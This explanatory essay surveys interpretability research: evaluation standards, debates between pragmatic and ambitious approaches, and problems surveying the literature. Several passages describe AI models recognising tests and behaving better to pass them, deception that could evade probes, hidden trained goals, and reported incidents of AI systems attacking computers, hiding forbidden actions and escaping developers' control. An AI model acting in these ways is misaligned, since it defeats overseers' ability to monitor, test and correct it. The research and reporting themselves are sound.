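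Most of BERT's layers may still contain information about grammar despite these results. Random layers preserve much of the information about which word they received, and knowing that a word is "the" is enough to know its part of speech. The control measures how much the trained network adds. What it measures also depends on what the researcher randomises. The Pythia test left the initial representations of words unchanged, so the comparison shows what training the later layers contributed. Other controls shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of layers or use a half-trained copy of the network. Most take little compute because nobody has to train another model.

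Beating random networks is, in the paper's own words, "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may all clear it. Suppose a network's input is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A always gives the right output, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because these two are the same size. Changing one neuron at a time does:

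| Experiment | Real network | Only A | Only B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result, so richer experiments can resolve some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found in small networks. But in a large model, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the candidate explanations. When none do, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report all the remaining explanations instead of picking one. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and studies of what people understand.

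### How far practice has followed

Faithfulness has been adopted more widely than the other standards, at least in what papers claim to evaluate. Of the 617 papers from 2023 and 2024 that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified with a language model, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. While 77% proposed a new method, only 11% formally defined their goal and only 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 language model answers they checked by hand.

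Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that a third offered only anecdotal evidence and a fifth included tests with users. The difference between that fifth and the 11% in the other review is not good evidence of a decline, because the two reviews covered different conferences and selected papers differently.

Suh and colleagues arrived at a far lower number: they found that 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, had tested explanations on people. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research, for papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". A second search narrowed the 18,254 results to 253 in which "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". They read these 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and counted those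 that had tested explanations on people.

They did not read the other 18,001 papers, and their second search left out the words "study" and "participant". It would miss abstracts that mention "a user study with 40 participants" or say "we asked 12 radiologists", as well as papers that describe their experiments only in the main text, so 128 is a minimum. Rong and colleagues searched for "user study" and "participant" and found 97 papers with human studies in five years of nine conferences. The two collections may overlap, but 97 is about three quarters of 128, and it would be surprising if nine conferences accounted for that share of all such studies in a decade.

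Suh and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection, noting that even a tenfold error would raise the share of papers with a human study only to 7%. They are right that most papers lack one, as every count shows. But the "fewer than 1%" in their title comes mostly from their keywords, and the share at leading conferences is probably closer to one in ten.

The studies that did exist also had problems. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part. Many used students in place of the pilots or doctors the explanations were meant to help, and many asked little more than whether participants found the explanation explainable. That question measures plausibility, so a paper can meet the demand for human testing and still provide no evidence that anyone understood the model.

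Practitioners are no stricter than researchers. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 35.3% had used quantitative measures to evaluate explanations and 11.8% had run a user study, while 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

### What researchers now ask for

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the most demanding definition of a mechanistic explanation. It has to

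- concern the network itself and not a larger system built around it,
- refer to things that really exist in the network,
- trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and
- be falsifiable.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. A table of the right answers for all sixteen rows is behaviourally faithful to the pixel network, but only the account in which each hidden neuron subtracts pixels from their mirror images is explanatorily faithful.

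This definition assumes that a trained network contains an explanation for researchers to extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their programme depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well. They also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. Guaranteeing a system's safety, for example, requires a more precise explanation than steering it roughly. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has also already assumed that features are sparse and linear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can't claim to have found a network's true algorithm while rival explanations fit the evidence equally well, though it doesn't reject the idea that there is one.

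In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues call work actionable if its insights guide decisions outside interpretability research. They grade it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well the researchers have tested that action. For example, Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and used them to teach grandmasters. Orgad, Barez and colleagues also say a method has to beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not just other interpretability methods.

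A false explanation can sometimes lead to a useful action, so usefulness alone is a poor test of truth. Orgad and colleagues partly guard against this by also asking whether changing the identified parts of a model has the predicted effect and leaves other behaviour unchanged. They don't expect every paper to lead to action, and they consider exploratory work essential.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to work on definitions and evaluation before adding more methods. Their checklist covers whether a paper defines its goal, makes falsifiable claims, tests faithfulness, names a real use and evaluates the explanation in that setting. They reject the comparison with deep learning, which advanced through trial and error with theory following later, because benchmark accuracy showed those researchers which ideas worked and explainability has no comparable signal. They would treat the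 value of a measure such as stability as a hypothesis, and test whether more stable explanations help people do a particular job. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for much the same in 2017. Moshkovitz and colleagues direct their criticism at methods that promise to help users, and exempt research on model internals that seeks only scientific understanding.

Kola Ayonrinde, who co-wrote the causal definition, argues in *Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (2025) that an explanation must be understandable to the person who receives it and effectively communicated, as well as faithful. If a model uses a concept that people lack, the researcher may have to teach it to them first, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters.

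### One explanation, five judgements

Suppose a hospital's neural network makes the same mistake as the pneumonia model in Lipton's example. Researchers report that twelve neurons detect asthma in a patient's record and lower the predicted risk of death. They have traced each step from the record to the prediction. When they copy the neurons' activations from a patient with asthma into the run for an otherwise identical patient without asthma, the second patient's predicted risk falls. Random networks don't show this effect, but another group of neurons in the trained network passes the same tests.

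| Standard | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal and falsifiable | Good | It identifies real parts of the network and their effects, and the copying experiment could have failed. |
| Statistical controls | Incomplete | It beats the random networks, but the report should include the other group of neurons. |
| Actionability | Doubtful | The hospital could learn the same thing by changing the asthma entry in a record and running the network again. |
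| Foundations | Undecided | The researchers have not said whom the explanation is for or tested whether it helps them. |
| Communication | Poor | A doctor could take it to mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia. |

Orgad and colleagues would probably prefer the simple rerun, because it takes less work and is enough to stop the hospital from using the network to decide whom to treat first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not consider the rerun a mechanistic explanation, because it doesn't show how the network gets from the record to the score.

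The doctor's misunderstanding is harder to fix by studying the network more. The doctor needs to know that patients with asthma survived because hospitals treated them more aggressively, and the network never received that information. The researchers could describe all of its neurons correctly, and satisfy the strictest causal definition, without discovering why asthma lowers the score.

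## Should researchers aim for full understanding or useful tools?

If one simple rerun shows that a network is flawed, a hospital can stop using it without knowing what its neurons do. Researchers disagree about whether developers of large language models can also manage without that kind of understanding. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability want tools that solve particular safety problems, even if the understanding behind them is incomplete, while supporters of ambitious interpretability want a full account of how a network computes its outputs. Since December 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both announced a move towards the pragmatic position.

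### A scan of the whole model

According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Work on circuits in InceptionV1 was an early attempt at this, and many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would make it possible for language models.

The plan appealed to people who worried about deceptive models. Testers can observe a model only in situations they have thought of, and a deceptive model could behave well in all of them. Someone who could read the model's algorithm could look for the deception directly, much as an engineer can search a cash machine's source code for a hidden command that empties it.

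In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He wrote that this goal had often felt very distant, but that recent breakthroughs had convinced him it might be possible before models became overwhelmingly powerful. His target was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

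Building useful tools is a more modest goal than full understanding. A tool might detect most problems in a model even if researchers can't explain the rest of it, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain produces speech.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025 Smith, Nanda and six others at Google DeepMind wrote that ambitious work, their own and other people's, had made disappointing progress. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach to them, for several reasons:

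- Superposition remained a problem, especially where a feature is spread over several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders still made large errors, with no sign that these would go away.
- Self-repair made it hard to get clear results from experiments that switch parts off.
- Models had begun to write long chains of thought, use tools and act over many turns, so explaining a single pass through the network no longer explained the behaviour.

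They also saw new opportunities because models had started to show behaviour that matters for safety, such as recognising tests or exploiting flaws in how developers score them. Researchers could also train a hidden goal into a model and check whether a method found it.

The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers can't try this on future models, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. In this example, the task is to suppress the difference in a current model that behaves differently during tests. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes and steering vectors, and develop more complicated ones only if these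 fail.

A proxy task can be badly chosen. Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test and still miss any real strategic deception. Their rule is that success on a proxy task should change a researcher's mind about whether the work has moved closer to the North Star.

In exploratory projects, they let people follow whatever looks interesting for a limited period, ideally two weeks, before looking for a task that can confirm the findings.

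Some of this rests on the team's aims rather than on evidence about networks. The team's main priority is for AGI to go well, and it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It thinks AGI is likely enough within two to five years to give extra weight to work that would be useful by then. The team would take roughly the same approach with other practical goals, but concedes that a North Star matters less to someone who only wants to understand networks. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not ask anyone to abandon it, but wants to judge that work by its results on tasks too.

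### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which subtracting a steering vector for test awareness raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. According to Smith and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The 0% rate was therefore poor evidence of how the model would behave in real use.

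Developers could write more realistic tests, but the DeepMind team thinks keeping them realistic enough will be very difficult. Lindsey's group at Anthropic instead changed the model's activations, using a vector made from just two prompts. Suppose a prompt that looks like a test has the activation (3, 1) and one that looks real has (1, 1). The difference, (2, 0), is the steering vector. Subtracting it from an activation of (2.5, 4) gives (0.5, 4). The first number drops to roughly its value in a real conversation, and the second stays the same.

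In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for simple methods. The researchers repaired a safety test that had stopped working, even though they understood very little of the model's internals.

The model's true rate of misbehaviour in real use could be higher or lower than 8%. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, which could make the figure too low, but altering the activations might itself cause bad behaviour, which would make it too high. Two prompts usually differ in more than one way, for example in tone, and the vector will include those differences too. Smith and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size, as Elazar and colleagues did with random directions in BERT. If those raised the rate just as much, test awareness would not explain the increase.

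### The case for full understanding

The same example can also worry someone who prefers the ambitious approach, because researchers who don't know why a vector works can't tell when it will stop working. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares this to fixing software by changing settings until the bug disappears. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. He writes that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are hoping the methods last long enough.

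Gao also argues that a mechanistic account would help with diagnosis when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour, for instance when nobody can tell whether it is scheming. He compares such an account to a debugger, which shows a program's internal state and can expose many wrong assumptions at once. Programmers often look for a fault by printing a few values, running the program again and guessing, but each run provides only a little information and the results can be misleading.

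Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can test the description of a feature by replacing the feature's real activations with the ones the description predicts, as Goodfire later did with neurons. They can test circuits with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the model's performance drops, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them gradually. He thinks incentives are a problem, because a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive in a paper than an older circuit.

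His evidence of progress comes from weight-sparse models, which he and his colleagues train so that nearly all of the weights are zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which leaves fewer paths to trace. The researchers pick a simple behaviour and remove every part of the model that it doesn't need. For example, one behaviour is closing quoted text in code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remains, early neurons detect the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head later copies the type to the place where the text ends.

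Gao compares these circuits with the name-choosing circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022. An attention channel is one of the numbers that an attention head uses.

| | Name circuit in GPT-2 small | Circuits in weight-sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 26 attention heads with 64 channels each | About half a dozen channels and neurons |
| MLP layers | Left in place without explanation | Explained as part of the circuit |
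| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | Average activation on similar sentences | Average activation on all kinds of training text |
| Model | Already existed | Trained to be interpretable |

The first circuit contains 1,664 channels, so the newer ones are more than 200 times smaller for behaviours that Gao considers about as complicated. The replacement is also stricter, because it uses an average over all kinds of text. An average over similar sentences still indicates what kind of sentence the text is, so the circuit doesn't have to work that out.

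The last row of the table shows the main weakness of the comparison. Gao guesses that the method could be extended to existing models, but the published circuits come from models built to be interpretable. Even in these models, randomly picked neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. The DeepMind team sees no sign that such models will become cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones. Gao hopes researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 by first building a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. The results are good evidence that training can produce readable circuits for simple tasks, but much weaker evidence that anyone can fully explain a model like Claude.

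Cammarata's essay on neurons has since given the ambitious side some encouragement that does concern existing models, though it is a working hypothesis.

### What would full understanding mean?

One reader of Gao's essay doubted that full understanding was a coherent goal. Models absorb so much detail about the world that no person could hold a complete explanation in their head. Being able to answer any particular question after a long investigation might be enough, but the investigator would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. Researchers could settle for a strong argument that falls short of proof, but the reader thought self-repair makes even that hard, and wondered how such a project would differ from pragmatic interpretability. The reader still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they seemed more likely to apply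 to future models.

Another reader defended ambitious work on the grounds that detecting a problem may not be enough to fix it. If a probe detects deception and developers train the model until the probe no longer detects it, they may have removed the deception, or they may have taught the model to represent it in a way the probe misses. A developer who understood where the deception came from could correct the cause, which requires more than a detector but not an understanding of the whole model.

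### Do measures of usefulness crowd out understanding?

Some of the DeepMind team's critics objected to how it chooses projects. One reader of the post by Smith and colleagues expected planning for impact to steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

Proxy tasks also raise a practical worry, because they make research on a model's internals compete with changing a prompt, which takes less time. A project may lose its funding because a simple baseline beat it, even if it taught researchers something true about the model. Meanwhile, a tool such as a natural language autoencoder can succeed by helping an auditor, even if nobody can trace its descriptions to their source.

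Smith and the others answer that a proxy task can test understanding itself. In one such task, auditors looked for a goal that colleagues had trained into a model. Another tests the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If the claim is true, removing the direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, which anyone can check.

This is a good answer for hypotheses definite enough to make predictions, but it is less helpful at the start of a project, when nobody knows yet what to predict. Cammarata studied polysemantic neurons for many months before he arrived at his view of them, and a two-week limit could have ended that work before it produced anything to test.

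### Training an assistant to understand the model

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt tried to combine the two positions. He agreed with the DeepMind team that research needs measurable tasks, but thought the team paid too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability take this structure seriously, but their approach seemed to him very indirect and possibly impossible.

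He proposed to train an AI assistant for the job:

1. Choose a task that requires knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting which neurons to switch off to stop a given behaviour.
2. Train the assistant on a very large number of examples.
3. Make the assistant pass on what it has learned in a form that people can inspect.

His example is predictive concept decoders, which he helped develop and which answer questions using a short list of concepts. He also suggests rewarding an assistant when its answers help a person, or a language model standing in for one, make correct predictions. One advantage is that developers can improve an assistant with more data and computing power, whereas labeling circuits by hand is limited by people's time.

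Under this plan the assistant might understand the network fully while people understand only the assistant's answers. People would then have to trust a second network, though they could check many of its predictions by experiment. The three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Steinhardt's assistants would have to do well on tasks like this, but nobody had trained the three tools for it, so the result doesn't refute him.

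### Critics outside the field and a reply

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the goal of full understanding. They argued that years of effort had produced little of practical value, and that it may be impossible to compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation that a person can grasp. This resembles Lillicrap and Kording's suspicion that image classifiers are more like Go than like tic-tac-toe. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended working from the top down, starting with the broad representations that govern behaviour. Hendrycks had helped develop one such method, representation engineering, which reads and changes directions in a model's activations. The vector in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit is a similar tool, so their criticism applies to attempts to explain every part of a model, not to all work on its internals.

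In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replied to several common doubts, including the view that good models can't be understood. He argued that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the goal impossible in principle. But as Hendrycks and Hiscott argued, complete access to a system doesn't guarantee that a short description of it exists.

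Others say that interpretability has not improved any models, but Potts gives counterexamples. Zeiler and Fergus designed a better image classifier in 2013 using their pictures of what a network responds to. Potts also credits careful study of how transformers represent word positions with helping to make today's very long inputs possible. Some of his examples depend on a broad definition of interpretability that includes informal analysis of networks.

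Potts was more doubtful about how useful interpretability is for safety. In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the cause by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no one identified a circuit. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams that try to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected such tests to eventually fail.

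The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon provided an example of tests breaking down. But Potts also advised the field to do deeper theoretical work and to "diversify away from AI safety", while Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved closer to AI safety.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey attributes this mainly to changes in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who monitor only a model's text may therefore miss more. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents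 want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted and what in its surroundings influenced the decision.

The team has therefore turned to monitors that inspect activations and to finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of the update, the team's investigators change the context, rerun the model, examine activations and look for the parts of the network involved in the behaviour. AI research agents have had some early success at finding these parts.

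Basic science continues, but Lindsey describes it as the study of "model cognition and generalization" at several levels of abstraction, and no longer mainly as breaking networks into components. The company cares about generalisation because it wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour in new situations. Sina connects this work with earlier global workspace research, which introduced the J-lens.

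Sina reports that Anthropic acknowledges its monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence, although they can catch problems that reading a model's text would miss. The monitors are still well short of Amodei's target of reliably detecting most problems by 2027, which is less than a month away.

### Agreement among researchers or the needs of employers?

OpenAI has also sought help from interpretability researchers. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, confirms that four outside organisations, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but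 pointed out that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

The arrangement shows that OpenAI wants Goodfire's help in checking its models, but not that OpenAI's researchers accept Cammarata's account of neurons. The Information reports that OpenAI's leaders held their talks with Goodfire in summer 2026, while staff were struggling to understand how the company's own AI had caused security breaches. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, also links the excitement about Cammarata's essay to a summer in which AI agents escaped their developers' control and companies were eager for better oversight.

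Most of Lindsey's reasons are about urgent practical needs. For example, a company whose models have broken into other people's systems needs explanations soon, whether or not full understanding is possible in the long run. Such reasons explain why Anthropic would change its priorities, but they are not evidence that the old goal was mistaken. The DeepMind team's observation that simple methods often match complicated ones is evidence about the methods themselves, and Wu and colleagues at Stanford found much the same when they compared ways to steer a model. But both findings are about today's models and may not apply to the later ones that Gao's argument concerns.

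The two announcements are also not fully independent. The DeepMind team built its case around an experiment by Lindsey's group, and both Lindsey and Nanda commented on drafts of Gao's essay. The field is also small enough that a decision by one or two large teams can change what much of it works on, even if few researchers change their views. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability.

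Anthropic supports both approaches. Its team now favours work that produces useful results within 18 months, but the company also backs Goodfire, where Cammarata hopes to understand whole networks neuron by neuron.

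## Why is the field so hard to survey?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic announced their new priorities in web posts, and a search of a research database is unlikely to find either post. Anyone surveying interpretability researchers' views will reach very different conclusions depending on which sources they search.

### From 23 papers to 5,199

*Unboxing the Black Box*, a review from November 2025, reports that searches of Web of Science, a large database of journal and conference papers, returned 1,963 publications from 2024 for "explainable artificial intelligence" and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability". But in the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues sorted, concept-based methods were more common than feature attribution. Someone who saw only the database counts would conclude that hardly anyone studies the inside of networks.

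The figure of 23 is doubtful. The review gives the same number for a search that also required the words "machine learning". It also mentions a search for "mechanistic interpretability" that returned 24 papers in April 2025, fewer than the 35 it lists for 2022 to 2024 alone. Still, an error of ten or twenty papers would leave a large gap.

The review describes two search problems that better search terms would not solve, because fixing one makes the other worse. A broad search for "mechanistic interpretability" returns papers from medicine and biology, where mechanistic explanations are common, including one that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain tumour. A narrow search misses work by researchers who study the inside of networks but don't use the term.

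Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, put much more work into the search and collected 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022. A keyword search found 3,101 papers whose title and abstract contained at least two of about twenty keywords, such as "explainability", "saliency" and "feature attribution". Jacovi then added papers from other people's lists, hand-picked relevant ones from the 2,000 works that the collection cited most, and followed citations in both directions until no new papers appeared. These later steps added about 40% of the collection.

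In a random sample of 100 papers from the keyword search, 99 belonged in the collection, but the sample does not measure how many relevant papers the search missed. The keywords did not include "probe", "neuron" or "circuit", so a paper on circuits that called itself "interpretability" research would match only one keyword. Jacovi acknowledged that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use the expected terms. The low count of studies with human participants was affected by the same weakness.

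### What the databases leave out

Much of the research also appears in places that databases cover poorly or not at all. Researchers post preprints, papers that no journal or conference has accepted yet, on sites such as arXiv. Anthropic published its main work on sparse autoencoders on its own website, and the logit lens first appeared in a blog post.

According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability work appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people even argued against publishing it because they feared it would help developers build more dangerous systems.

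### Two communities, one subject

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the confusion over the word "mechanistic" through the field's history. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing neural networks since about 2016 and founded a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish work on image classifiers from saliency maps. The approach was new in computer vision, but when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers were already studying neurons, attention and probes there.

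Many later interpretability researchers came from outside NLP, often because they worried about the dangers of advanced AI. They discussed their results on forums that NLP researchers rarely read, so the word "mechanistic" now has four meanings.

| Meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" | Does the probe count? |
|---|---|
| Finding causal mechanisms inside a network | No, unless the researcher also intervenes on the activations |
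| Describing anything inside a network | Yes |
| Work by the community that grew up around the term | Only if the researcher belongs to it |
| All interpretability research | Yes |

The split led people to rediscover methods and to credit the wrong work. In 2023, one NLP researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda attributed activation patching to a paper that Meng and colleagues published that year, but two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. He also classed patching as mechanistic and ROME, the editing method from the same paper, as not mechanistic. Reading lists in other guides began with work from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could easily miss earlier research.

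Researchers overlooked earlier criticism as well as failing to credit earlier work. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers did not run a similar check on sparse autoencoders until 2025. Someone might have done so sooner if more people had known both literatures.

Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the NLP side, and they support their account with examples and social media posts rather than a count of missing citations. However, they got feedback from Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newcomers with making the field popular. They also report that many NLP researchers have adopted the new label, partly because students and funders like it. Some of the growth in papers on "mechanistic interpretability" therefore comes from researchers relabeling the kind of work they already did.

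### What citations and surveys of opinion can show

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied in *From Insights to Actions* whether interpretability research influences the rest of NLP. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, made up of all papers from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, the works these papers cited, and the works that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

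A few famous papers can distort an average, so the citation analysis compared random pairs of papers. In 2023, an interpretability paper had more citations than a machine translation paper 57.1% of the time. Most citations of interpretability papers came from other subfields. In the survey, 133 of the 138 respondents considered interpretability research important. Most thought that progress in the previous five years would have been slower without it but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

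Interpretability research's influence on other subfields had limits. Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from other subfields that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and over a third of the 456 proposed new methods. But of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work.

These results cover a broader subject and a narrower set of people than the title suggests. Mosbach and colleagues counted any work whose main aim was to understand how language systems behave, including tests of their robustness. They started from two NLP conferences and left out the main machine learning conferences, forums and company websites. PhD students made up 41.3% of the respondents, and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. Mor Geva co-wrote both this study and two of the field's recent reviews.

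Even a perfect citation count would not show what researchers believe. In Jacovi's collection, the original LIME and SHAP papers were the two computer science papers most cited by other computer science papers. But critical citations raise the count too, and Slack and colleagues cited both papers to show how to fool the methods. Old citations also still count after researchers change their minds. *Zoom In* keeps the citations it received as evidence for superposition, although Cammarata, who co-wrote it, no longer interprets the evidence that way.

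The survey asked people whether interpretability was important, which is different from asking which methods they trust. Someone can consider the field essential and still think most of its methods fail. About 10% of the respondents who named something the field lacked mentioned agreement on reliable methods.

### Late citations and missing failures

Citations also take time to accumulate. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. Total citations rose by publication year until 2020 and then fell. They suggest that the pandemic may have hindered research, or that the later papers have not had enough time to be cited.

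Li and colleagues report that knowledge now spreads faster in AI, but some of the apparent acceleration could come from how they measure it. One of their measures of citation speed is 25 divided by the number of days a paper takes to reach 25 citations, so a paper that takes 500 days has a speed of 0.05 citations per day. This measure excludes papers with fewer than 25 citations, so it includes a recent paper only if that paper gathered citations quickly. Slower papers of the same age will enter the calculation years later and lower the average.

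Citations take time to accumulate, so counting them favours older interpretability methods. In December 2026, LIME was ten years old and natural language autoencoders were seven months old. A ranking by citations would put LIME far ahead, regardless of what researchers thought of the two methods.

Failures are even harder to find, because researchers have less reason to write them up. Suppose 20 teams try a useless method, and each has a 5% chance of getting a good result by luck. On average, one team will succeed. If only that team publishes, the literature contains one success and no failures. Unpublished failures are hard to count, so it is hard to say how much this distorts the field. Surveys can also miss failures that researchers do report. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders, among the most influential in recent years, came out as an online post. A survey limited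 to journals and conferences would have included earlier successes but not the post.

### Three reviews and what became of their methods

Reviews of the field also become outdated quickly. The table lists methods that three reviews presented as central and the status of each method in December 2026.

| Review | Method | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values | Common for debugging, but insufficient by themselves |
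| | Rule extraction | Impractical for large networks |
| | Pictures and labels for single neurons | Popular again, though researchers dispute how clean neurons are |
| Davies and Khakzar, 2024 | Probes | Useful as cheap detectors |
| | Dictionary learning, including sparse autoencoders | Lower priority at Google DeepMind, but good for unexpected discoveries |
| | Circuit discovery | Active, with doubts about whether a circuit is the only explanation |
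| *Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025 | Activation patching | A standard causal test with known pitfalls |
| | Logit lens | Still in use, with newer versions such as the J-lens |

Zhang and colleagues ranked logical rules highest in explanatory power because they defined an explanation as ideally taking the form of rules. Their overview table includes neither circuits nor sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders for language models did not exist yet, but Olah and colleagues had published *Zoom In*, their paper on circuits, in March 2020, before a journal accepted the review in July 2021.

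By 2024 the emphasis had moved to mechanistic work, but Davies and Khakzar were wary of studying single neurons. They objected that a neuron was not guaranteed to match one concept, and that large models had millions of neurons with no accepted way to choose which to study. Two years later, Goodfire had AI agents describe neurons, which makes the number of neurons less of an obstacle. Researchers still debate whether single neurons match single concepts.

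*Unboxing the Black Box* lists eleven milestones in mechanistic interpretability, none later than 2023. But the review appeared in November 2025, eight months after Anthropic's work on attribution graphs and Google DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders.

Most of what the three reviews say about how each method works is still correct, but their choice of which methods to cover became outdated much faster. A student can still learn how rule extraction works from Zhang and colleagues, but would get a poor idea of what to work on.

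### Machine-written surveys and arXiv's rule

Language models can now draft a survey in minutes. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) compare the resulting surge in surveys to an attack that shuts down a website by flooding it with requests. They collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv between 2020 and 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in their titles. The number of these papers rose every year, and three detectors of machine-written text gave sharply higher scores to those posted after 2022. In one case, more than five reviews of the same new technical standard appeared within about a month.

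Lin and colleagues also compared reference lists and found that surveys on similar topics shared less than 40% of their references before 2022 and more than 60% afterwards. The samples were small (one covered ten surveys), and two careful authors working independently would also cite many of the same works. But the overlap matters when looking for agreement, because five surveys that recommend the same method may all repeat what one language model tends to write, even though they look like five independent opinions.

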